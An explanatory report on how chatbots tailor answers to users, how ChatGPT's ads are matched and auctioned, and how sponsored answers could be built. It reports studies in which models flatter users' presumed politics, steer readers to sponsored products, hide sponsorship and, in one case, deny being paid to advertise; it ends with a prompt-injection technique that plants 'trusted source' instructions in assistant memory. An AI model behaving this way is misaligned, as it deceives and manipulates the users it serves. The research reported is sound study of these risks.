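Averaging across users can completely hide political adaptation, because answers for people on the left and right move in opposite directions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for an opinion on 450 short news items. In some runs, the system prompt described the user as one of nine American political types. Other language models scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

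All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the description of the user, even when the user had expressed no view. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved furthest, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left, while Mistral Small 3.2's answers spanned only 4 points in total. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's answers still moved 6.9 points to the right. The scoring models agreed less in this part of the test, so the exact size is uncertain.

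These effects are probably larger than a typical user would see, because the prompt stated that the model was writing for a user with this background, which encourages it to tailor its answer. The prompt also instructed the model not to mention the user's social category, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot would normally tell users that it had tailored its answer.

The effect was smaller with the real students. Jain and colleagues had them rate, on a four-point scale, how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Adding a student's chats made no significant difference by itself. Ratings rose only where the model had accurately inferred the student's politics. They rose by 0.20 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 with GPT-4.1 Mini for each one-point increase in accuracy on a five-point scale.

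### Medical answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models responded when 12 invented users asked how to quit smoking. The study collected 2,880 responses, half of them with an added system prompt. Without that prompt, every model named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of answers to teenagers and 88% of answers to the 40- and 68-year-olds.

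Some of this may be sensible protection. These medicines are not approved for adolescents in the United States, and the country's official task force on prevention considers the evidence for that age group insufficient. But the models were not running in a service for teenagers with published limits, so a teenager could not know what the answer left out.

Self-described experts received fewer facts than novices in five of the six models, which protection can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 of seven basic facts and experts 2.74. Adapting the answer this way could be reasonable, since a lung specialist may not need to hear about nicotine patches, but the models had no evidence that the claim of expertise was true. The invented experts also had different jobs and smoking histories, and software counted the facts by matching words.

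The added prompt required the models to give everyone the same core facts but let them vary tone and vocabulary. It narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults in all six models, by 25 to 62 points. It also required them to name prescription drugs to 16-year-olds, so Yousefi and colleagues conclude that any such set of required facts should take age into account.

A chatbot may change its advice even when users say nothing about themselves. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people before questions such as whether a symptom needs medical attention. Llama 3 70B answered differently for Black and white users on slightly under half of the medical questions, and was more likely overall to tell Black users to seek care. The average shifts look small, since the researchers' charts for yes-or-no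 answers only go up to about 0.1 in log odds, which is 2.5 percentage points when a model is evenly split between yes and no. The researchers also chose medical questions on which the models were most uncertain, and the earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style.

### From test prompts to real accounts

Most of these experiments used invented people, and hardly any used the apps that people use:

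| Study | Who the users were | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Invented biographies, a few adapted from real students' | API |
| Yousefi and colleagues | Invented users | API |
| Fu and colleagues | Descriptions of political types | Models queried directly |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Invented people | Models queried directly |
| Kearney and colleagues | Real people's earlier chats | Two open-weight models |
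| Jain and colleagues | Real students' chats and profiles made from them | Models queried directly |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Real prompts with substituted names | New answers generated by OpenAI |
| Wang and colleagues | 800 real users | Their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts |

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their accounts and return the answers. They also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but 35% of answers from users' accounts. On a medical question with one correct option, the answers from users' accounts included all four options, some of which never appeared through the API.

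*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) attributes this gap to personalisation. Personalisation is probably part of the cause, but the apps can also add a system prompt and use different sampling settings, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects from memory. Greater variety also doesn't show that any group received worse answers. Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black and white men and women, but they compared accounts with the API, not these groups with each other.

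An artificial biography can therefore show that a model can treat users differently, but not how often a hosted chatbot does so. It may overstate the effect by packing several obvious cues into one paragraph. In the recommendation test, invented profiles produced more variety than real accounts did. It may also understate the effect, since a real account can hold years of detail. Researchers can't settle this through the API because it lacks the memory features of the commercial apps. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) came closer to real use by giving ChatGPT accounts invented personas through memory and custom instructions, and found that answers leaned towards each persona's politics. It used only three accounts, so it can't show how common this is.

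### The case for personalisation

The argument for personalising a chatbot's answers is that the same answer doesn't serve everyone equally well. A person on warfarin, a beginner and a specialist may all be worse off with a generic reply. Eloundou and colleagues accept that even demographic personalisation could be justified in some contexts if it makes answers more useful on average, but they note that a name is an unreliable guide to demographics.

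The experiments don't refute this, because they hardly test for benefits. Knowing where a user grew up can only harm the answer to a science question with one right answer, or make no difference. None of these studies counts how often a remembered allergy or medicine improves a reply. They test the more modest assumption that irrelevant information about a user is harmless, which turns out to be false for many models.

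The harm also varies so much between models that it can't be an unavoidable result of personalisation. GPT-4 answered science questions about equally well with every biography in the table, and GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable with a memory profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction. That would help when a user asks who was right in an argument, but the software would need to recognise which facts matter. If it left out the warfarin note because a user had only asked about a headache, the user would lose the benefit that best justifies memory.

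## How do advertisements in chatbots work now?

The past chats and memories that personalise an answer can also influence which advertisement appears below it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The test included logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

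Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in 2024 that he hated ads and found their combination with AI "uniquely unsettling". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* recounts that by November 2025 he was no longer completely against them. He still thought it would be "catastrophic" to let companies pay for a better place in ChatGPT's recommendations, but he was more open to ads that did not affect the recommendations.

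### Who sees the ads

An ordinary ChatGPT ad is a card labelled as sponsored that appears below the answer. It links to the advertiser's website and shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image.

Only ChatGPT's free and Go plans carry ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers have to move to a more expensive plan to avoid ads. OpenAI has promised always to offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company has not ruled out putting them on other paid plans.

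OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts that it knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. But Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May 2026 that, in the United States, advertisers can also reach people who haven't logged in. The exclusion is probably harder to apply to these visitors because they have no account history from which OpenAI could estimate their age.

At launch, OpenAI also ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) tested 50,006 American prompts about buying things. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. About one in seven of all ChatGPT's ads were for the wrong topic.

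Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, and its healthcare category may include products that OpenAI doesn't consider sensitive. The figure therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule, but it suggests that the rule covers less than a user might expect from the word "health".

### From a conversation to an ad

Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT what to pack for a first camping trip with small children. A tent shop has already written an ad and set the most it will pay for a click. It has also supplied a context hint, a description of conversations where its products might be relevant, such as "families new to camping". OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that hints guide how ads are matched to conversations but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular one.

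*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises OpenAI's October 2026 description of the rest of the process. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to look for possible ads. A language model trained for this task also interprets the conversation and suggests possible ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model can take several messages into account, so the children's ages could matter even if the parent mentioned them much earlier.

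Other software checks whether each candidate ad is eligible and estimates how relevant it is and how likely people are to engage with it. Filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting choices, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.

The remaining ads go into what OpenAI calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The help page doesn't give a formula, but in a common version each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. The ad with the highest score wins, and its owner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score:

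price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance.

If the tent shop bids $4 with a relevance of 0.9, it scores 3.6. A holiday resort that bids $6 with a relevance of 0.5 scores 3.0. The tent shop wins and pays 3.0 / 0.9 = $3.33 if the parent clicks. The resort would have won with a bid above $7.20. At launch OpenAI wrote that it would show the most relevant ad first, but in an auction of this kind a less relevant ad can win with a high enough bid.

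A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model then writes a neutral introduction for the ad, and the card appears below the packing list. OpenAI may also have altered the ad. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that the company can modify headlines, resize images, change the page an ad links to and translate the ad's text.

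The first advertisers on ChatGPT had to commit at least $200,000 and paid about $60 per thousand views. Since May, smaller American businesses have been able to buy ads through a self-service tool. Advertisers can also buy through outside companies, most recently Magnite and PubMatic. According to people familiar with the deals, cited in The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, advertisers use the two firms' software to set budgets and place bids, while OpenAI's own system controls the ads.

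### What the ad system uses and what advertisers receive

Users can switch off ad personalisation, and a separate setting controls whether the ad system may use past chats and memory. Based on OpenAI's launch post and what the company told AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, the settings work as follows:

| Information about the user | Personalisation on | Personalisation off |
|---|---|---|
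| Current conversation | Used | Used |
| Past chats and memory | Used if the user allows it | Not used |
| Earlier reactions to ads | Used | Not used |

These statements date from February. OpenAI has since added geographic targeting and custom audiences, which are groups of people an advertiser particularly wants to reach. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether either still applies to people who have turned off personalisation. Its use of older conversations also depends on the country, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

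Even with personalisation off, the ad system can use everything in the current chat to choose an ad. If the parent has just mentioned a divorce and a tight budget, the system can take both into account.

OpenAI says that advertisers don't receive chats, memories or personal details, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. An advertiser can still learn something from a click, because the link can include a tag that identifies the ad. If a tent shop runs one ad for beginners and another for mountaineers, it can reasonably guess what a visitor was discussing. If that visitor buys a tent, the shop could attach the guess to a name and address.

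OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) mentions the OpenAI Pixel and the Conversions API, which advertisers use to measure the results of their ads. Tools of this kind report what people do on the advertiser's website, such as buying something, to the company that sells the ad space.

The promise about advertisers also doesn't cover other companies whose software runs on a chatbot's web pages. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) recorded the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots while sending them a sensitive prompt. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and 15 sent the chat's web address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how people use a website. The figure of 17 covers practices that vary widely in seriousness,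 since an identifier reveals far less than the text of a conversation.

### The promise that ads do not influence answers

OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." In the camping example, the tent shop should not be able to pay for a mention in the packing list. OpenAI says the ad system uses different services, models and code from the system that writes answers, and that an ad failure doesn't delay the reply.

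A little outside evidence comes from a technical analysis, described by AI Beat (2026), of the data that ChatGPT sends to a browser. The ads came as separate objects in the same stream as the words of the answer. That fits OpenAI's description, but browser data can't show what the answering model was trained or instructed to write.

The promise covers the influence of ads on answers, but it doesn't rule out the advertising business influencing the product's design. A company that sells ads has a reason to prefer longer conversations and more talk about shopping. If it rewarded a model in training for asking "Would you like me to compare some tents?", users would get different answers even though the ad system never altered them.

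dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, an article for a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that ads bring in a second customer, and that the developer will start to shape its users to suit that customer. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* adds that users can't check whether training has tilted answers towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods.

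Neither article presents evidence that OpenAI has done this, and the company says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. But it has to measure helpfulness somehow, and its use of thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. A measure linked to advertising revenue could also change answers without anyone planning it.

Outsiders have studied the ads more than the promise. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an August 2026 paper by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, used 91 simulated accounts designed to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, about three ads per 100 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and usually promoted a company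 rather than a single product.

Accounts associated with lower incomes received more ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, or roughly 18% for each extra $10,000. The researchers couldn't determine whether advertisers' choices, the content of the conversations or OpenAI's own system caused this, so the difference isn't evidence that OpenAI aims ads at poorer people. They found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

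This audit examined which ads appeared, not whether they changed the answers. Deda's study provides only indirect evidence about that. In 96.37% of ad placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. But an answer can recommend a company without citing its website, and the figure doesn't show how often the same companies would have appeared if ChatGPT had no ads.

A direct test would compare many answers to the same questions before and after a company starts advertising, using similar companies that never advertise as a control. It would still miss a general shift towards shopping that favoured no particular advertiser. Until someone runs such a test, users have to rely mainly on OpenAI's promise. Asking ChatGPT is no substitute, because it can be wrong about its own ads. When a reporter at AdExchanger asked why no ads had appeared, ChatGPT replied that they were only shown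 on mobile phones, which OpenAI said was untrue.

### Sponsored agents and pictures

Since September 2026, OpenAI has been testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with a "business-sponsored agent", according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The parent could, for example, ask the tent shop's agent whether a four-person tent is big enough.

The agent works on a business's behalf, so users shouldn't expect it to have the independence that OpenAI promises for ChatGPT's own answers. The phrase "business-sponsored" doesn't make clear whether the business or OpenAI writes the agent's instructions, which matters if the agent gives false information about a rival's tent. Users must click an ad to reach the agent, but they may forget the difference between it and ChatGPT after a few messages, since they are still chatting with an AI in much the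 same way.

On 5 October, OpenAI announced an ad format with large product pictures and a "Learn more" button, shown while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) presents the format as a way to explore products. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts. According to Keys's *ChatGPT to begin displaying image-based ad spots* (2026), it was due to start in the United States later that month with a few buyers.

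This ad appears while the user is waiting for the result and has little else to look at. It could give OpenAI a reason to tolerate longer waits, which the promise about answers doesn't cover. There is no sign that the company has slowed anything down.

MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has also tested cards that show several advertisers at once. These cards give OpenAI more ad space to sell, and they could also be better for users, because someone looking for a tent could choose from three shops instead of one.

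### What other providers do

Google put ads in its AI products before OpenAI did, but in search rather than in its chatbot. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and to 11 more countries by that December. AI Mode also carries ads. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no current plans to put ads in the Gemini chatbot. He argued that people trust an assistant in a more personal way than they trust a search engine.

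Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot chatbot and keeps them separate from the answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official positions as of May 2026. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system that Microsoft's assistant has used. Its "Opportunity Gate" looks for moments when an ad is unlikely to annoy the user, and another part then finds, ranks and selects the ads. In a 20-day live test, the system raised revenue per thousand by 22% and the share of opportunities filled with ads by 74%. These commercial results don't show whether users welcomed ads at the moments the gate chose.

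Meta's use of chats to choose ads on its other services can affect what someone sees long after a conversation has ended.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude will remain free of ads, including sponsored links next to conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that the user didn't ask for. In February 2026 it advertised this during the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials showed fictional chatbots interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and wrote that OpenAI would never run ads that way.

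The commercials misrepresented ChatGPT's ads, which are labeled and appear below the answer. But Anthropic's pledge is broader than OpenAI's because it rules out these labeled ads as well as ads that influence the answer's text. Both pledges are company policies, which can change quickly, as Altman's change of mind shows.

### Who pays for a free chatbot

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that running ChatGPT is expensive and most people don't want to pay for it. Without ads, the free version might have lower limits or weaker models. That would most hurt people who can't afford a subscription, while subscribers who dislike ads lose nothing when others accept them. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users said they preferred ad-supported access and paying users said they preferred subscriptions, which gives the argument some support.

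Ad revenue is still small for a company of OpenAI's size. On 31 August, it was running at $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. OpenAI's computing alone cost an estimated $9 billion or more in 2025, so ads at that rate would pay for about a ninth of it. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aims for $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. With 1.2 billion users, the 2030 goal would require about $83 in ad revenue per user each year. OpenAI could reach it with more users, more ads or higher prices, but the company would be much more tempted to let ads shape the product than it is at a dollar per user.

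In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a provider that sells both subscriptions and ads, a legal limit on ads makes the service less annoying or less biased but also reduces what the provider can earn by improving the cheaper plans. Users may therefore gain or lose from a stricter limit, depending on how much ads worsen the service. The size of that effect is an assumption in the model, and nobody has measured it well for ChatGPT.

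Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to run ads. People tell ChatGPT about their medical fears and religious doubts, and Hitzig argued in a New York Times essay that advertising built on these conversations could end up "manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

This objection applies even if ads don't change the answers. A well-timed ad after an honest answer could still take advantage of someone who has just described being lonely or short of money. OpenAI's excluded topics and its personalisation setting reduce the risk, but people often mention these problems while discussing something else, and a filter may miss them.

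In March 2026, OpenAI reported, without publishing figures, that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed them. Steady trust suggests that people don't feel misled, but the kind of manipulation Hitzig fears would work best on people who don't notice it, and their trust would stay the same.

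## What happens when a sponsor shapes the answer itself?

A user can ignore an ad below an answer, but a sponsored response is harder to recognise. If the tent shop could pay for a place in the parent's packing list, the list would look like any other. As of December 2026, no large chatbot provider has been documented selling such responses, and OpenAI rules them out for ChatGPT. Its Sponsored Agents come closest, but users reach them only by clicking an ad.

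Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes "rampant speculation" among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. These sightings are weak evidence, because a model can mention a popular brand just because the brand appeared in its training data. But sponsored responses are easy enough to produce that several research teams have built chatbots that give them. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, consider their commercial use "just a step away".

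### A chatbot that slips products into its answers

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that the researchers built to look like ChatGPT, running on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Their software assigned each request a topic, such as travel, and randomly picked one of ten products listed under that topic. It also guessed the user's age, interests and personality from the chat. It then prompted the model to work the product into its answer where relevant. If someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, the chatbot might recommend a particular calorie-tracking app.

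The researchers recruited 179 people in the United States and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each participant used a version with no ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads labelled by a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then rated the chatbot before anyone mentioned advertising.

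In the groups that saw ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in an answer and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people whose answers carried the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only a few clicked on it.

With GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible, helpful, convincing and relevant than the version without ads. Some mistook the links to sponsors' websites for references. Labelling the ads lowered GPT-4o's ratings on every quality in the main questionnaire, although people still found the labelled version more helpful and credible than the ad-free one. Labelling also made people trust the chatbot less and feel less inclined to follow its suggestions.

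The groups compared had about 30 people each, too few to measure small differences, and the group sizes in the paper add up to 176 rather than 179. The chatbot advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, on average about eight times per conversation. A commercial version could advertise less often, which would probably make the ads harder to notice.

The ads made the answers only slightly less accurate. When the researchers ran their ad system on GPT-4o mini, its score fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on a test of general knowledge and from 30.8% to 28.2% on a coding test, and four other scores changed by less than a point. But accuracy scores don't measure all of the harm. One participant's cover letter included praise for the design tool Canva, which an employer would have read as the applicant's own words. When another participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise,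 it answered no.

### Persuading people to choose a book

Ratings don't show whether sponsored answers change what people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers to pick an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. Each reader used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro). The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality.

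| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot that described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

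The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

Switching from search to chat made little difference until the researchers told the model to persuade. It then wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and often added warnings or doubts about the alternatives. It rarely made things up. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had criticized the others or barely described them. A reader could check every statement about the recommended book and still miss this steering.

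The label's effect is uncertain. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled version two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the participants may also have differed slightly. Still, more than half of the people who saw the label chose a sponsored book, which is good evidence that a label leaves much of the persuasion intact.

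People who faced persuasion did not seem to want their books less than others did. When offered a dollar instead, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. After the researchers revealed the steering, this share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. But the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, so even a poor match was probably a decent book. Being steered to a bad loan or an unsuitable insurance policy could cost someone far more.

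### When the model has to choose between user and sponsor

Salvi and colleagues ordered the models to persuade, whereas the system prompt in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) only encouraged the model to favour flights by airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much.

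In another test, the user asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and the right-hand column shows how often they then failed to mention the sponsorship:

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
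| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude favoured the sponsor least often but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, so how rarely a model favours a sponsor is a poor guide to whether it will disclose one. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but some models, mostly older or weaker ones, left out the price.

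Clues about a user's wealth also affected the recommendations. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to well-off users and 49% to poorer users, so the quality of the advice depended on a guess about the user's income.

Wu and colleagues also described a user in serious financial trouble and told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1% of answers. The other nine models did so in at least 60%, even though the instruction gave them a reason to refuse.

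Instruction-following explains part of these results. Developers train models to give a system prompt priority over the user, and a travel company is entitled to promote its partners. But telling models to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably protect users. With that instruction, the rate of sponsored recommendations from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often rose above 90%. Most other models could be steered towards the user, though not always completely.

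Users can also partly protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on twelve models with a short request for one added. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero in OpenAI's. The request did not solve the problem of harmful products such as payday loans. It also helps only users who think to make it, and those who don't suspect a sponsor have little reason to.

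The five models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. These experiments show how models behave when given a commercial instruction, but they provide no evidence that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini receives one in its own app.

### Three ways to build a sponsored response

The simplest method is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "Recommend this shop's tents when camping comes up." All the experiments on people described above used this method. A provider can add such a line in minutes, change it for each customer and remove it when a contract ends. The main risk for the provider is that someone extracts the prompt.

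Another method uses retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. If the tent shop pays to have its product page included among those documents, or placed above its rivals' pages, the model can summarise them faithfully and still favour the shop. The main system prompt need not mention the sponsor. Tang and colleagues also used retrieved product information, which let their chatbot advertise brands absent from the model's training data.

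*CAVEAT* (2026) shows how much placement alone can affect a model. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a shopping agent in a simulated shop. With no commercial influence, the agent always bought the best product for the user's request. When the shop put products it wanted to sell in sponsored slots near the top of the search results, with labels the model could read, the agent chose the best product only 63.3% of the time. One set of inferior products went from no purchases in 60 attempts to 48 after moving into a sponsored slot.

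The third method sells influence over the choice of words. Duetting and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction that takes place before every token. Each advertiser has its own language model, which supplies the probabilities the advertiser would like for the next token, and makes a bid. One way to combine them is an average weighted by the bids. If advertiser *i* bids *b*ᵢ and wants a word to have probability *p*ᵢ, then

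probability of the word = (*b*₁*p*₁ + *b*₂*p*₂ + …) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + …).

Suppose a tent shop bids 2 and wants the next word to be "tent" with probability 0.8, while a holiday resort bids 1 and wants that probability to be 0.2. Weighting each preferred probability by its bid gives (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. If the shop raises its bid to 4, the probability rises to 0.68. A higher bid always moves the result towards what the bidder wants. Duetting and colleagues show that rules with this property allow second-price payments, like those in ChatGPT's ad auction.

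A simplified version shows why an advertiser would then bid honestly. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints "tent" if the number is below the word's probability. If the draw is 0.55, the shop's bid of 2 is enough, because 0.55 is below the word's probability of 0.6. Any bid above 1.4 would also have been enough, so the shop pays 1.4.

Suppose having the word "tent" in the answer is worth 2 to the shop. If the shop bid below 1.4, it would lose a word it could have had for less than its value. Bidding above 2 would not lower the price and could make the shop overpay. If the draw were 0.7, for example, the shop would need to bid more than 5 to get the word, and would then pay 5. The shop therefore does best by bidding exactly what the word is worth to it, and it doesn't have to guess its rivals' bids.

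This protects against dishonest bids but not necessarily against exaggerated preferences. If the shop's model assigned a probability of 1 instead of 0.8, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.73, closer to the shop's true preference of 0.8.

The formula also leaves out the reader's interests. The parent might be better off borrowing a tent or renting a cabin, but nobody bids for those words. The provider could add its own unsponsored model as a bidder to represent the parent. If that model gave "tent" a probability of 0.3 and had a weight of 3, the word's final probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.45. But the provider would set that weight, and raising it would leave less influence to sell.

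An answer written this way would be hard to label, because advertisers would have partly paid for every word and there would be no separate ad to mark. It would also be expensive to produce, since a 300-token answer with ten advertisers would need 3,000 sets of probabilities. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) points out how much communication this would require and suggests that advertisers bid on finished text instead. Duetting and colleagues describe their demonstration as a proof of concept, and there is no public evidence that any chatbot uses such an auction.

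### Would reputation prevent hidden sponsorship?

A large provider may be unwilling to sell hidden recommendations because it has a lot to lose. People can switch to another chatbot in minutes, and Anthropic already advertises Claude as free of ads. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's survival often depends on users having good experiences, which gives it a reason to limit what sponsors can do. The experiments also suggest that discovery would hurt the provider, since some of Tang and colleagues' participants felt angry and tricked when they learned about the ads.

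But users can punish only what they notice. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot hid its persuasion, 14.6% of people reported any bias. The study's other figures imply that about 10% did so even when the chatbot described every book neutrally and only placed sponsored ones first, so a provider that secretly steered its users might face only slightly more suspicion than one that didn't. This fits the speculation about ChatGPT, which people already accuse of paid placement without proof.

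Competition could even reward companies for hiding their sponsors. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants preferred GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads to its answers without ads, and labelling the ads lowered the ratings. If chatbots competed mainly on ratings like these, a company that hid its sponsors would beat both a competitor that labelled them and one that had none. This advantage would not last if the ads led to enough bad purchases, but a user who buys a mediocre tent rarely finds out which tent a neutral adviser would have recommended.

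The company may not see the harm in its own data. *TourMart* (2026), which studies travel chatbots that earn commissions, points out that companies usually compare versions of a chatbot by how many people book. A message that steers someone towards an unsuitable trip with a high commission can raise bookings as much as one that finds them a better trip.

The argument from reputation is stronger when it relies on insiders and attentive critics rather than ordinary users. An open market in sponsored answers would need sales staff, contracts, invoices and thousands of advertisers who knew what they were buying. Any of the staff or advertisers could talk to a journalist. The outcry over Fable 5's hidden safeguard shows that a few critics can force a provider to change course within a day, although in that case Anthropic had published the evidence itself.

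A major provider that secretly sold influence over its answers on a large scale therefore seems unlikely to keep it secret for long. Concern for reputation protects users much less against a private deal with one or two partners, or against a provider favouring its own products, because few people would know. It also protects them less from a little-known deployer, such as a travel site whose chatbot runs on someone else's model, which has less of a reputation to lose.

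### Promotion that the provider never sold

A company can also try to influence a chatbot without paying its provider. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. These buttons open the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request. The user expects a summary, but the request also tells the assistant to "remember [Company] as a trusted source" or to recommend that company first.

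Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, as well as free tools for making them. The researchers call the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning. If the assistant saves the instruction to its memory, one click could affect answers to unrelated questions weeks later. The user would probably take the result for neutral advice, or might suspect the provider of selling the recommendation.

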